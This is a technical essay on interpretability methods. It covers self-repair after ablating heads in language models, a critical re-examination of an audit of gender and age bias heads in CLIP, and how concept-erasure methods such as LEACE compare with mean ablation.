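Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text. They also used resample ablation, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. They measured self-repair as

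$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in the correct token's score} - \text{change in the head's direct effect}.$$

If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and so enlarges everything the other components have written. If no other component changes, the correct token's score changes by

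$$\Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\times\text{original score} + \frac{S}{S'}\times\text{change in direct effect}.$$

If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, without any later head or MLP changing its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

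Mean ablation doesn't avoid the rescaling problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, rescaling enlarged the other contributions on 99% of the selected tokens under mean ablation, compared with 91% under resampling and 100% under zero ablation. The obvious remedy is to hold the scale at its original value during the ablated run.

Other results suggest that rescaling is sometimes a minor factor. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of the increase in their effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they measured to rescaling. Their figure doesn't contradict the larger one for ablated heads, because they replaced a neuron's value with its value on a matched statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

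### Is the model repairing anything?

Ablating a head can have a small effect either because later components were already cancelling the head's output or because they repair the damage. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models. In both, a component writes a value $x$ equal to the input $u$, and ablation sets $x$ to zero. In the first model, a later component always writes $-x$, so the output is zero with or without the ablation. In the second, a later component writes nothing when $x = u$ and writes $u$ otherwise, so the output is $u$ with or without the ablation.

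Ablating the component changes neither model's output. It would be correct to conclude that the component has no influence on the answer in the first model, but wrong to conclude the same about the second, where the component supplies the whole answer until someone removes it.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is of the cancelling kind. To test this, they weakened the signal from the most important neurons in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed level and then jumped. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines,

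$$E(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, from 1 for the original signal to −1 for its reverse. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 had clearly negative slopes, 16 had clearly positive ones, and the other 13 had no clear slope. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

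This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those models, but it comes from a single true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also picked components that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account. They were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and they contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the original three heads.

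There is also evidence that cancellation is normal in these models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during ordinary runs of five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to add a vector to the residual stream that partly opposed the previous layer's. When they strengthened one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed it, the next layer often added something similar to the missing output.

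This can't explain all self-repair, since GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern. Cancellation between whole layers also doesn't show that any particular head has a counterpart that cancels it.

A researcher with a null result can compare the direct and total effects, then hold later components at their original values, one group at a time, to see which of them account for the difference. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the most important heads should generally still stand out. Ablation is most likely to misclassify heads with moderate effects.

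| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanations | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the head changes predictions | The predictions depended on how its output varied in this dataset | The mean is an unfamiliar value, or any ablation in this layer does similar damage | Insert several of the head's real outputs, and ablate random heads from the same layer |
| Ablation narrows the difference between women's and men's margins | The head's output varied with something that goes with gender | The head responds to hair, clothing or setting | Use matched inputs that differ in one attribute |
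| The head distinguishes matched inputs that differ only in gender, and ablating it changes predictions | The head carries gender information that affects predictions | An earlier component worked out the gender, or other heads carry it too | Ablate earlier components and check the head's output, then remove the information from other heads |
| A probe finds gender in the head's output, but ablation changes nothing | Information that goes with gender is present | No later component reads it, or another head duplicates it | Exaggerate the head's signal, and ablate it together with similar heads |
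| Ablation changes no labels | The labels on these inputs don't require this head's variation | The margins changed without crossing zero, or the output hardly varied | Measure the margins and the variance of the output, and try more varied inputs |
| Two heads do nothing when ablated separately but matter when ablated together | The model needs the variation from at least one of them | They are duplicates, or one is a backup for the other | Ablate one while holding the other's output fixed |
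| The direct effect is large but the total effect is small | Later changes offset most of the head's direct contribution | A backup took over, a later component stopped cancelling the head, or the final scale changed | Hold the scale and then later components fixed, and weaken the head's signal in steps |

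## A worked audit: gender and age heads in CLIP

Yasser and colleagues wanted to know which of the 384 heads in CLIP's ViT-L-14 image encoder carry gender or age information that affects how CLIP labels people's occupations. They ranked the heads by how closely each head's output matched words like "woman" or "elderly", described the heads in plain English, and mean-ablated the suspected heads to see whether the predictions depended less on gender or age.

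They write that no earlier work had tried to trace demographic bias to individual components of an image encoder of this kind, but at least two studies had. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, linked certain CLIP heads to social biases, and Yeo and colleagues located heads to correct them. The 2026 audit is still a good test case because it reports each suspected head's effect separately and compares the whole group with random heads.

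### The photographs and their labels

The photographs come from *FACET*, a fairness benchmark by researchers at Meta (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 32,000 images of 50,000 people in 52 classes, mostly occupations and pastimes. Trained annotators in six countries judged each person's gender presentation and age group (under 25, 25 to 65, or over 65) from the picture. The labels therefore record how people look to others, which may differ from their actual gender or age.

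Yasser and colleagues removed ten classes they describe as sinks for predictions, such as "patient", "student" and "backpacker". That left 25,416 images in 42 occupations, and CLIP chose the right occupation for 64.30% of the images.

About 72% of FACET's images show someone whom annotators saw as male, and 26% show someone they saw as female. Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the images, so if the proportions are similar in the 42 occupations, the mean is about three-quarters of the way from the women's typical output to the men's. Ablating a head that responds only to gender would then move the women's photographs about three times as far as the men's and leave everyone with a mostly male signal. Giving women and men equal weight in the mean would avoid this.

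The difference between a doctor and a nurse is also hard to see in some photographs. Gustafson and colleagues let annotators give a person two classes, citing the example of someone in scrubs, who could be either. When they tested a smaller CLIP model, they accepted either label as correct. An audit that accepts only one would count some reasonable answers as errors. Annotators may also have used a person's gender to decide between the two, in which case the labels treated as correct contain some of the stereotype the audit is meant to measure.

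### Ranking heads by their average output

To find candidate heads, Yasser and colleagues used five short texts for each gender, age group and occupation. For women these included "Woman", "Feminine face" and "She". They turned the texts into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and used the average of the five as the direction for that concept. Researchers usually find such a direction by training a classifier on example images, but CLIP makes this unnecessary because its text and image vectors share a space.

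For each head and each occupation $p$, they averaged the head's projected output over all photographs of that occupation. Calling this average $v_p$, they computed its cosine similarity with the occupation's direction $t_p$ and with each demographic direction $t_d$:

$$S_{\text{occ}} = \cos(v_p, t_p), \qquad S_d = \cos(v_p, t_d).$$

A head became a suspect if it met two conditions for at least one occupation. Its similarity to the occupation had to exceed a threshold in absolute value, $|S_{\text{occ}}| > \tau_{\text{occ}}$. It also had to favour one demographic direction clearly over the others. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions with the largest and second-largest absolute similarities, the condition is

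$$|S_{d_1}| - |S_{d_2}| > \tau_{\text{gap}}.$$

This ranking has a serious weakness because it uses a head's average output for an occupation, while mean ablation tests the part of the output that varies. A head that wrote the same "woman" vector for every photograph could easily rank high, yet mean-ablating it would change nothing.

The absolute values cause another problem. Suppose a head's average output for doctors points exactly from "female" towards "male". Its similarities to the two directions are then equal and opposite, say 0.3 and −0.3, so the difference between their absolute values is zero, and the ranking would reject what looks like the clearest possible gender head. Passing the ranking is therefore weak evidence about a head and failing it is even weaker, so most of the evidence has to come from the ablation.

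### Describing heads with TextSpan

Yasser and colleagues also described each head using TextSpan, an algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues devised in 2023. It starts with a pool of short descriptions, such as "A photo of food" or "Image with a red color", and a head's outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ on many images. It aims to find a small set $\mathcal{T}$ of descriptions whose vectors account for as much as possible of the variation in those outputs:

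$$\text{explained variance}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k - \bar{c}) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

There is no formula for the best set of descriptions, so TextSpan picks them one at a time. It measures how much the head's output varies along each description's vector and selects the description with the most variation. It then removes that direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions' vectors and repeats, so that each new description captures variation the earlier ones did not.

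TextSpan describes the input-specific part of the output, $c_k - \bar{c}$, which is also the part that mean ablation removes. It therefore matches the ablation better than the ranking does.

The descriptions for some heads have an obvious theme. One head's top three were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much the descriptions capture by keeping only the part of each late head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and mean-ablating everything else. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

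Other heads have no clear theme. Madasu and colleagues measured this by having ChatGPT name the concept shared by a head's top five descriptions, then asking three language models whether each description fitted the name. A description counted as a match only if all three agreed. ChatGPT named one head "Professions", although its descriptions included Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg. At most one of the five counted as a match, so a name like this shouldn't be taken as the head's function.

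Yasser and colleagues added 42 occupations and six demographic groups to the roughly 3,500 general descriptions, and kept the top 20 for each head. TextSpan can choose only from this pool, so a head that responds to long hair may get the description "woman" if the pool has no good description of hair. Their claim that a head encodes demographic information by construction if a gender description best explains its variation is therefore too strong. Every FACET photograph also shows a person, so gender descriptions may well appear among the top 20 for many heads. Counting how often gender descriptions appear for heads outside the suspected group would show how strong this evidence is.

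The audit identified four gender heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. The names give the layer and the head, counting from zero, so L23H4 is in the last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues had already described three of these heads in the same kind of model, before anyone had added demographic groups to the pool:

| Head | Its first descriptions in the original pool |
|---|---|
| L21H2 | A photo of a woman; a photo of a man; energetic children |
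| L21H10 | A playful winking expression; joyful toddlers; a close-up of textured plastic |
| L22H14 | A silver color; play of light and shadow; a white color |

L21H2 seems to respond to people, and gender seems to be a large part of what it distinguishes. L22H14 looks like a colour head. Yasser and colleagues report that L23H4 got descriptions of both a woman and the male group in their extended pool.

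### Measuring bias with Cramér's V

To measure how strongly predictions depend on gender or age, Yasser and colleagues use Cramér's V, a standard measure of the association between two sets of categories. For photographs of one occupation, they make a table with a row for each demographic group and a column for each label CLIP assigns. Let $n_{gk}$ be the number of people in group $g$ who get label $k$, and $e_{gk}$ the number one would expect if labels didn't depend on the group, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of photographs $N$. If $m$ is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller, then

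$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(m-1)}\sum_{g,k}\frac{(n_{gk}-e_{gk})^2}{e_{gk}}}\;.$$

V is 0 if every group gets the same mix of labels. With two groups, it is 1 if they have no labels in common.

The doctors make a convenient example because the groups are almost the same size, with 180 men and 179 women. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of men and women who get label $k$, equal groups simplify the formula to

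$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{p_k+q_k}} .$$

| CLIP's label | Men | Women | $(p_k-q_k)^2/(p_k+q_k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 39.4% | 78.2% | 0.128 |
| Doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% | 0.112 |
| Anything else | 23.4% | 8.4% | 0.071 |

The last column adds up to 0.311. Half of that is 0.155, and its square root is 0.394. Yasser and colleagues report 0.399, which is slightly higher because they divide the "anything else" row further.

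V doesn't show which gender gets a label more often or whether the label is correct. If CLIP called every doctor a nurse, V would be 0. V also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance produces some difference between groups. Even if labels were unrelated to gender, 359 doctors would typically give a V of about 0.07 with three labels and 0.20 with fifteen. It is therefore safer to compare V before and after an ablation on the same photographs than to compare it between occupations.

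Gender was significantly associated with the labels in 19 of the 42 occupations, and age in seven. Yasser and colleagues corrected for running 42 tests, so no more than about 5% of these findings should be false positives. Nurses had the highest V for gender, at 0.450. CLIP correctly labelled 83.1% of the female nurses but only 44.9% of the male ones, and it labelled a fifth of the male nurses as doctors.

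### The overall result

Yasser and colleagues mean-ablated the four gender heads together and compared the result with ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. They did the same with three suspected age heads.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | V for gender | V for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 | |
| Four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 | |
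| Three age heads | 64.50% | | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% ± 0.45 | | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

Ablating the gender heads lowered V by 0.019, leaving 95% of its original value, and gave CLIP about 107 more correct answers. Ablating the random sets left V unchanged on average, and the results varied by only about 0.002, so almost no other disturbance in these layers would have had the same effect.

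The meaning of the overall V of 0.381 is unclear. It is too high to be a plain average over the 19 significant occupations. The five with the most gender bias have Vs of 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255, and the rest are lower, so the average can't be more than 0.28. The overall figure for age is also too high to be a plain average.

One possible explanation is that Yasser and colleagues put all the photographs in a single table. In that case, even a perfect classifier could have a V above zero, because a larger share of the women than of the men may be nurses. The overall V would mix CLIP's errors with real differences in who does which job, so the 5% reduction would be hard to interpret as a reduction in bias. The results for single occupations don't have this problem.

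### Was the test circular?

Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ and $\tau_{\text{occ}}$ by trying 2,400 combinations. For each one, they ablated all the heads that passed and recorded V and the accuracy. They kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy, then reported its V and accuracy on the same photographs. Because they selected on both measures, the reported result was bound to favor a lower V and could not show a loss of accuracy.

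The paper acknowledges the risk of circularity and offers three defences. First, the search selects thresholds, but the similarity scores that determine which heads pass don't depend on the ablation. Second, ablating random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect. Third, TextSpan and the changes in individual occupations point to the same conclusion.

The defence based on thresholds is partly right. Two thresholds applied to fixed scores can produce far fewer groups of heads than a free choice among all 384, so the search can't fit the noise as closely. But the thresholds determine which heads are ablated, so the search still influences the choice.

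The comparison with random sets favors the suspects, because the random sets weren't chosen by such a search. A matching control would try many random sets, keep the one with the lowest V that didn't reduce accuracy, and compare it with the suspects. If random sets varied normally with a standard deviation of 0.002, we would expect the best of 2,400 to lower V by about 0.007. That is well short of 0.019, so luck in the search probably doesn't explain the whole reduction.

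Each random set includes one of the 16 heads in layer 23. If the draw can include the suspect heads, about one set in 16 would contain L23H4, which seems to have by far the largest effect. The small spread among the ten random sets suggests that none of them contained it, but a longer random search would soon find it without using any text prototypes. The control therefore supports the claim that these four heads affect the association between gender and labels, but not that the ranking is a good way to find such heads.

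Yasser and colleagues measured the changes in individual occupations on the same photographs they used for the search, so these changes are not independent evidence. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring the effect on the other half would answer most of these doubts without new data.

### The doctors

The clearest results are for doctors. The table gives the percentage of each group that CLIP labelled "doctor" or "nurse" after each ablation.

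| Heads ablated | V | Men: doctor | Men: nurse | Women: doctor | Women: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

Ablating all four heads more than doubled the share of women whom CLIP correctly classified as doctors, while the figure for men rose by about one percentage point. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 23.8 to 8.7 percentage points. CLIP still classified more than half of the women as nurses, compared with 36.7% of the men.

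After ablation, CLIP labelled 41 fewer photographs of the women "nurse" and 29 more "doctor", so 12 more had some other wrong label. Yasser and colleagues are right that most of the predictions that changed from "nurse" moved to the correct occupation. They also show photographs that CLIP labelled correctly only after ablation, but they chose these from the successes and ablated ten heads to get them, so the photographs illustrate the effect but add little evidence for it.

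The men's results hardly changed, as expected if the mean is mostly male. But if the heads responded only to gender, ablating them should have moved the men slightly towards "nurse". Instead, five fewer of the 180 men were labelled "nurse". This could be chance, or the heads may respond to something common in photographs of doctors, such as scrubs or a hospital ward. The mean covers all 42 occupations, so inserting it would weaken that signal for both men and women. Using a separate mean for doctors would help distinguish the two explanations.

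### How much is due to one head?

For the doctors, ablating L23H4 alone lowered V by 0.162, and ablating all four heads lowered it by 0.187. Yasser and colleagues conclude that L23H4 accounts for 87% of the reduction.

But the effects of the heads don't add up in this way. The separate changes for the four heads are −0.162, −0.044, −0.043 and +0.003, which sum to −0.246. By the same method, L21H2 would account for 24% of the joint reduction and L21H10 for 23%, so the total would be well over 100%. V isn't a linear function of the heads' outputs, and ablating either of two heads can correct the same photograph, which counts only once when both are ablated.

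After L23H4 was ablated, ablating the other three heads lowered V by a further 0.025. Ablating those three first would show how much L23H4 adds when it is ablated last. If they lowered V by 0.084, the sum of their separate effects, then ablating L23H4 as well would lower it by another 0.103, or 55% of the total reduction. The size of L23H4's contribution depends on the order in which the heads are ablated.

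Ablating L22H14, whose TextSpan descriptions suggest colour, had almost no effect on the results for doctors. Here the descriptions and the ablation result are consistent with each other but not with the ranking.

### What the final sum leaves out

Yasser and colleagues classified each image by summing the recorded outputs of the model's heads and MLPs. They ablated a head by replacing its term in that sum, so the experiment measured only direct effects.

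This makes little difference for L23H4, because only the MLP in its own layer and the final scaling and projection come after it. The heads in layer 21 are followed by two more layers of attention, which might add to their effects or cancel them. The method misses most of the effect of early heads, because they act mostly through later ones.

Yasser and colleagues attribute this limitation to early layers staying close to their mean behaviour across images. But Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only direct contributions in their ImageNet experiments, so early heads may still vary a lot.

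This also weakens the suggestion by Yasser and colleagues that gender information passes through a narrow bottleneck just before the output. Their method can detect only heads that write directly to the output, so it will find late heads whether or not there is a bottleneck. The four heads it flagged are 1% of the model's 384 heads, but about 6% of the 64 in the last four layers, where the method can detect heads. Measuring total effects for every head would be a fairer test of how concentrated the information is.

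### The age heads

The suspected age heads were L21H5, L22H4 and, again, L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age by 0.002. Ablating random heads raised it slightly, so the difference from the control is 0.004, which is larger than the spread among the random sets but still tiny.

The same ablation lowered V for gender by 0.015, almost as much as ablating the four gender heads did. Yasser and colleagues attribute most of this drop to L23H4. Their supposed age heads therefore affected gender bias much more than age bias.

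Guards had the highest V for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones.

| Heads ablated | V for age | Young (159) | Middle (460) | Older (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 89.3% | 69.1% | 44.8% |
| L21H5 | 0.234 | 88.7% | 68.7% | 44.8% |
| L22H4 | 0.246 | 90.6% | 70.0% | 44.8% |
| L23H4 | 0.252 | 89.3% | 67.6% | 41.4% |
| All three | 0.247 | 89.9% | 68.3% | 44.8% |

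Ablating L23H4 lowered gender bias among doctors but raised age bias among guards. Yasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the head carries more than one kind of demographic information.

The group of older guards is too small to support much of a conclusion. The fall from 44.8% to 41.4% is a change from 13 correct answers to 12. All five values of V in the table match a calculation with two columns, "guard" and "any other label", so the effect of that one photograph can be calculated. If it had kept its label, V would have been 0.244 instead of 0.252, which means that more than half of the increase in age bias comes from one image.

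The ranking may have failed to find the right heads for age, as Yasser and colleagues acknowledge. This is a better reading of the guard results than their other claim, that the results confirm a highly diffuse encoding of age. The ranking has weaknesses unrelated to age, one of the three heads it picked mainly affects gender, and there was less age bias to reduce to begin with. Ablating each late head separately and measuring V for age on occupations with enough older people would be a much better test of whether any single head matters.

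### Where the errors went

Ablating the four gender heads raised accuracy for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, lowered it for seven and left it unchanged for one. Average accuracy across the 19 rose from 58.1% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points for soldiers and fell by 5.4 points for nurses, the largest drop.

A head that pushes women towards "nurse" makes CLIP worse at recognising female doctors and better at recognising female nurses. Ablating it should reverse both effects. Yasser and colleagues say the heads had inflated accuracy for male nurses, but it seems more likely that the drop in nurse accuracy after ablation fell mostly on women, whom CLIP had been recognising as nurses nearly twice as often as men. If so, the ablation narrowed the gender gap among nurses by making CLIP worse at recognising female nurses. Separate accuracy figures for male and female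 nurses would settle this.

This trade-off is the main reason Yasser and colleagues call mean ablation a diagnostic tool. It can show that a head carries information the classifier uses, but removing that information redistributes the predictions without making the classifier neutral. They add that mean ablation can't remove only the demographic part of what a head contributes.

They also claim more specifically that silencing a head biased towards one demographic value can push predictions towards another value of the same attribute, leaving the model biased in a different direction. The results for doctors and nurses don't show this. Among doctors, the gap shrank but still favoured men. Among nurses, the known change is a loss of accuracy. Together, these results show errors moving from one occupation to another.

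Craftsmen come closest to supporting the claim:

| Heads ablated | Men: craftsman | Women: craftsman | Men: seller | Women: seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 38.6% |
| L23H4 | 38.6% | 39.2% | 15.4% | 32.3% |
| All four | 38.6% | 41.1% | 15.2% | 31.0% |

CLIP originally recognised male craftsmen 9.9 points more often than female ones, but after the ablation it recognised women 2.5 points more often. About 15 more women and 17 fewer men got the right label, so the model became fairer by this measure without becoming more accurate. With only 158 women, the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. CLIP still mistook women for sellers twice as often as it did men.

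## Why silencing a head does not remove bias

Mean ablation makes one head's output identical for every input, including inputs about women and men. This does not guarantee that the model treats the two groups equally, because its output also depends on all the other heads and MLPs. Their contributions may favour either group, so silencing one head can leave the overall bias smaller, larger or reversed.

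### Subtracting one head's gap

Let $s(x)$ be the margin by which CLIP prefers "doctor" to "nurse" on a photograph $x$. With the final scale held fixed, this margin is a sum of contributions $s_k(x)$, one for each component of the model. Now compare men and women who are all doctors. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the group gap in the margin splits up in the same way:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{male doctor}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{female doctor}] = \sum_k G_k .$$

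Mean-ablating head $j$ makes $G_j$ zero. If the other components keep their original values, the new gap is

$$G_{\text{after}} = G - G_j .$$

Suppose the total gap is +2, meaning the model favours men for "doctor". Three heads have gaps of +0.5, +3 and −1, and the rest of the model adds up to −0.5.

| Head's own gap | Total gap after ablating only this head | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | The bias shrinks by a quarter |
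| +3 | −1 | The bias reverses and now favours women |
| −1 | 3 | The bias grows by half |

The head with a gap of +3 was masking a bias of 1 towards women in the rest of the model. The head with a gap of −1 was offsetting part of the model's bias, so removing it increases the bias.

The total gap shrinks only if $G_j$ has the same sign as $G$ and is less than twice as large. It disappears only if $G_j$ equals $G$. Ablating several heads subtracts the sum of their gaps, so silencing every head that favours men can reverse the total gap. Here, removing the heads with gaps of +0.5 and +3 leaves −1.5.

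A large effect under mean ablation doesn't show which of these cases applies. With equal numbers of male and female doctors in the reference dataset, the average squared change in the margin is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \text{average variance within each gender} + \frac{G_j^2}{4}.$$

Squaring $G_j$ removes its sign. If the heads' outputs don't vary within each gender, the three heads score 0.0625, 2.25 and 0.25. The head whose removal increases the bias therefore looks four times as important as the head whose removal reduces it to 1.5. A head with no group gap can also score highly, for instance if it responds to surgical masks, which men and women wear equally often.

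This arithmetic covers direct effects only. If later layers recompute their outputs, the other gaps can change as well.

### The mean that stays behind

Ablation also leaves a constant in place of the head's output, and that constant affects the labels. Suppose a head adds +1 to the margin for "doctor" on photographs of men and −1 on photographs of women. If 80% of the reference photographs show men, the mean is

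$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6 .$$

The head now contributes +0.6 for everyone. This closes the head's own gap of 2, but its contribution has fallen by 0.4 for men and risen by 1.6 for women. The decision boundary has also moved: the model now chooses "doctor" whenever the other components contribute more than −0.6. With a balanced reference dataset, the mean and the boundary would both be 0.

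The position of the boundary matters when other components still treat the groups differently. Suppose that, for photographs of doctors, the rest of the model contributes 1 on average for men and 0 for women, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Ablating the head then leaves a gap of 1 in the average margin, whatever the reference dataset. The gap in labels depends on who was in that dataset:

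| Men in the reference dataset | Everyone receives | Male doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 94.5% | 72.6% | 21.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 65.5% | 27.4% | 38.1 |

The mostly male dataset gives the best results for doctors of both genders, but photographs of nurses receive the same +0.6, which pushes some of them towards "doctor". Balancing the dataset is still a sensible default, though it doesn't minimise the gap.

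The optimal constant that Li and Janson propose wouldn't solve this problem either, because it is chosen to preserve the original model's predictions, both good and biased. In this example, the constant that minimizes squared changes in the margin on the mostly male dataset is 0.6.

### Equal scores, equal error rates and correct answers

Even a method that controlled the whole output would need a definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict. Consider 100 men, of whom 80 are doctors and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are doctors and 80 are nurses. Here are three possible classifiers:

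| Classifier | Men labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "doctor" | Male doctors recognised | Female doctors recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labels half of each gender "doctor", with as few errors as possible | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 70% |
| Labels everyone "nurse" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A classifier that is always correct has equal error rates for men and women, but it labels a far larger share of men "doctor". Equalising those shares forces it to make mistakes, and the only real doctors it mislabels are men. A classifier that labels everyone "nurse" is useless, even though its error rates and shares are both equal.

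He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of this conflict for average scores. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of men and women who are doctors, and suppose that within each gender, doctors score $d$ higher than nurses on average. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of male and female nurses, the overall averages are $m_1 + \pi_1 d$ for men and $m_0 + \pi_0 d$ for women. Making them equal requires

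$$m_1 - m_0 = -(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,d .$$

In the example, $\pi_1 - \pi_0$ is 0.6, so if $d$ is 2, men must score 1.2 lower than women in the same occupation. Equal overall averages for the two genders therefore create a gap between men and women with the same correct answer. This gap is avoided only if gender and occupation are unrelated in the data, or if the average score no longer distinguishes doctors from nurses.

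A researcher who wants to reduce bias has to choose between these goals before choosing heads. Mean ablation of one head isn't designed to achieve any of them. In the CLIP audit by Yasser and colleagues, for example, silencing four heads narrowed the gap in accuracy among doctors but made the model worse at recognising nurses.

### Removing only the demographic part

If a head carries useful information alongside gender, mean ablation removes both. Suppose a head writes two numbers, one for occupation (1 for doctors, −1 for nurses) and one for gender (1 for men, −1 for women), and the margin for "doctor" is the first number plus half of the second. With equal numbers of photographs of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses, both means are 0, so mean ablation sets both numbers to 0 for every photograph.

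| Photograph | Head writes | Original margin | Margin after replacing both numbers with their means | Margin after replacing only the gender number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Female doctor | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Ablating the whole head closes the gender gap of 1 within each occupation, but it also removes the difference of 2 between doctors and nurses. Replacing only the gender number closes the same gap and leaves the useful information intact.

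In a real network, gender is unlikely to have a coordinate of its own, so researchers look for a direction instead. Let $u$ be a vector of length one pointing in that direction, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the average internal vectors for the two groups. Affine concept editing changes each vector $v$ to

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\bigr).$$

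The edit sets $\langle v', u\rangle$ to $b$ for every input and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. This is mean ablation of a single direction, with both groups weighted equally in the mean.

The direction to remove is usually computed as the difference between the group averages, but this can mix gender with occupation. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women are doctors, the averages are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). Their difference, (1.2, 2), points partly towards occupation, so removing it would also remove some of what distinguishes doctors from nurses. Computing the direction from inputs in which gender and occupation are unrelated avoids this.

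Editing one direction of one head removes that head's gap more cleanly, but the total gap is still $G - G_j$. To control the total, the edit has to apply to the final sum, or to the residual stream at enough points that other components can't restore the difference.

### What LEACE guarantees

The best-understood edit of this kind is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. For a vector $x$ with mean $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the formula is

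$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\bigl(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. With two groups, it removes at most one direction. Among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that gives both groups the same average vector.

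Belrose and colleagues prove that the groups have equal averages exactly when no linear predictor can infer the group better than a constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including logarithmic loss. To see why equal averages are enough, suppose we replace every vector with its group's average. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor now receives the same vector for everyone, so it can only make a constant guess. So it couldn't have beaten the best constant guess on the original vectors.

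This guarantee is much stronger than anything mean ablation of a head provides. If a researcher applies LEACE to CLIP's final image vector, the average inner product with any text vector is the same for both groups, whichever components produced the original difference. (CLIP then divides by the length of the image vector, which can reintroduce a small difference.)

However, the guarantee covers average scores rather than labels. Suppose half of the men score 1 and half score −1, while three-quarters of the women score 1 and a quarter score −3. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that accepts everyone with a positive score accepts 50% of the men and 75% of the women.

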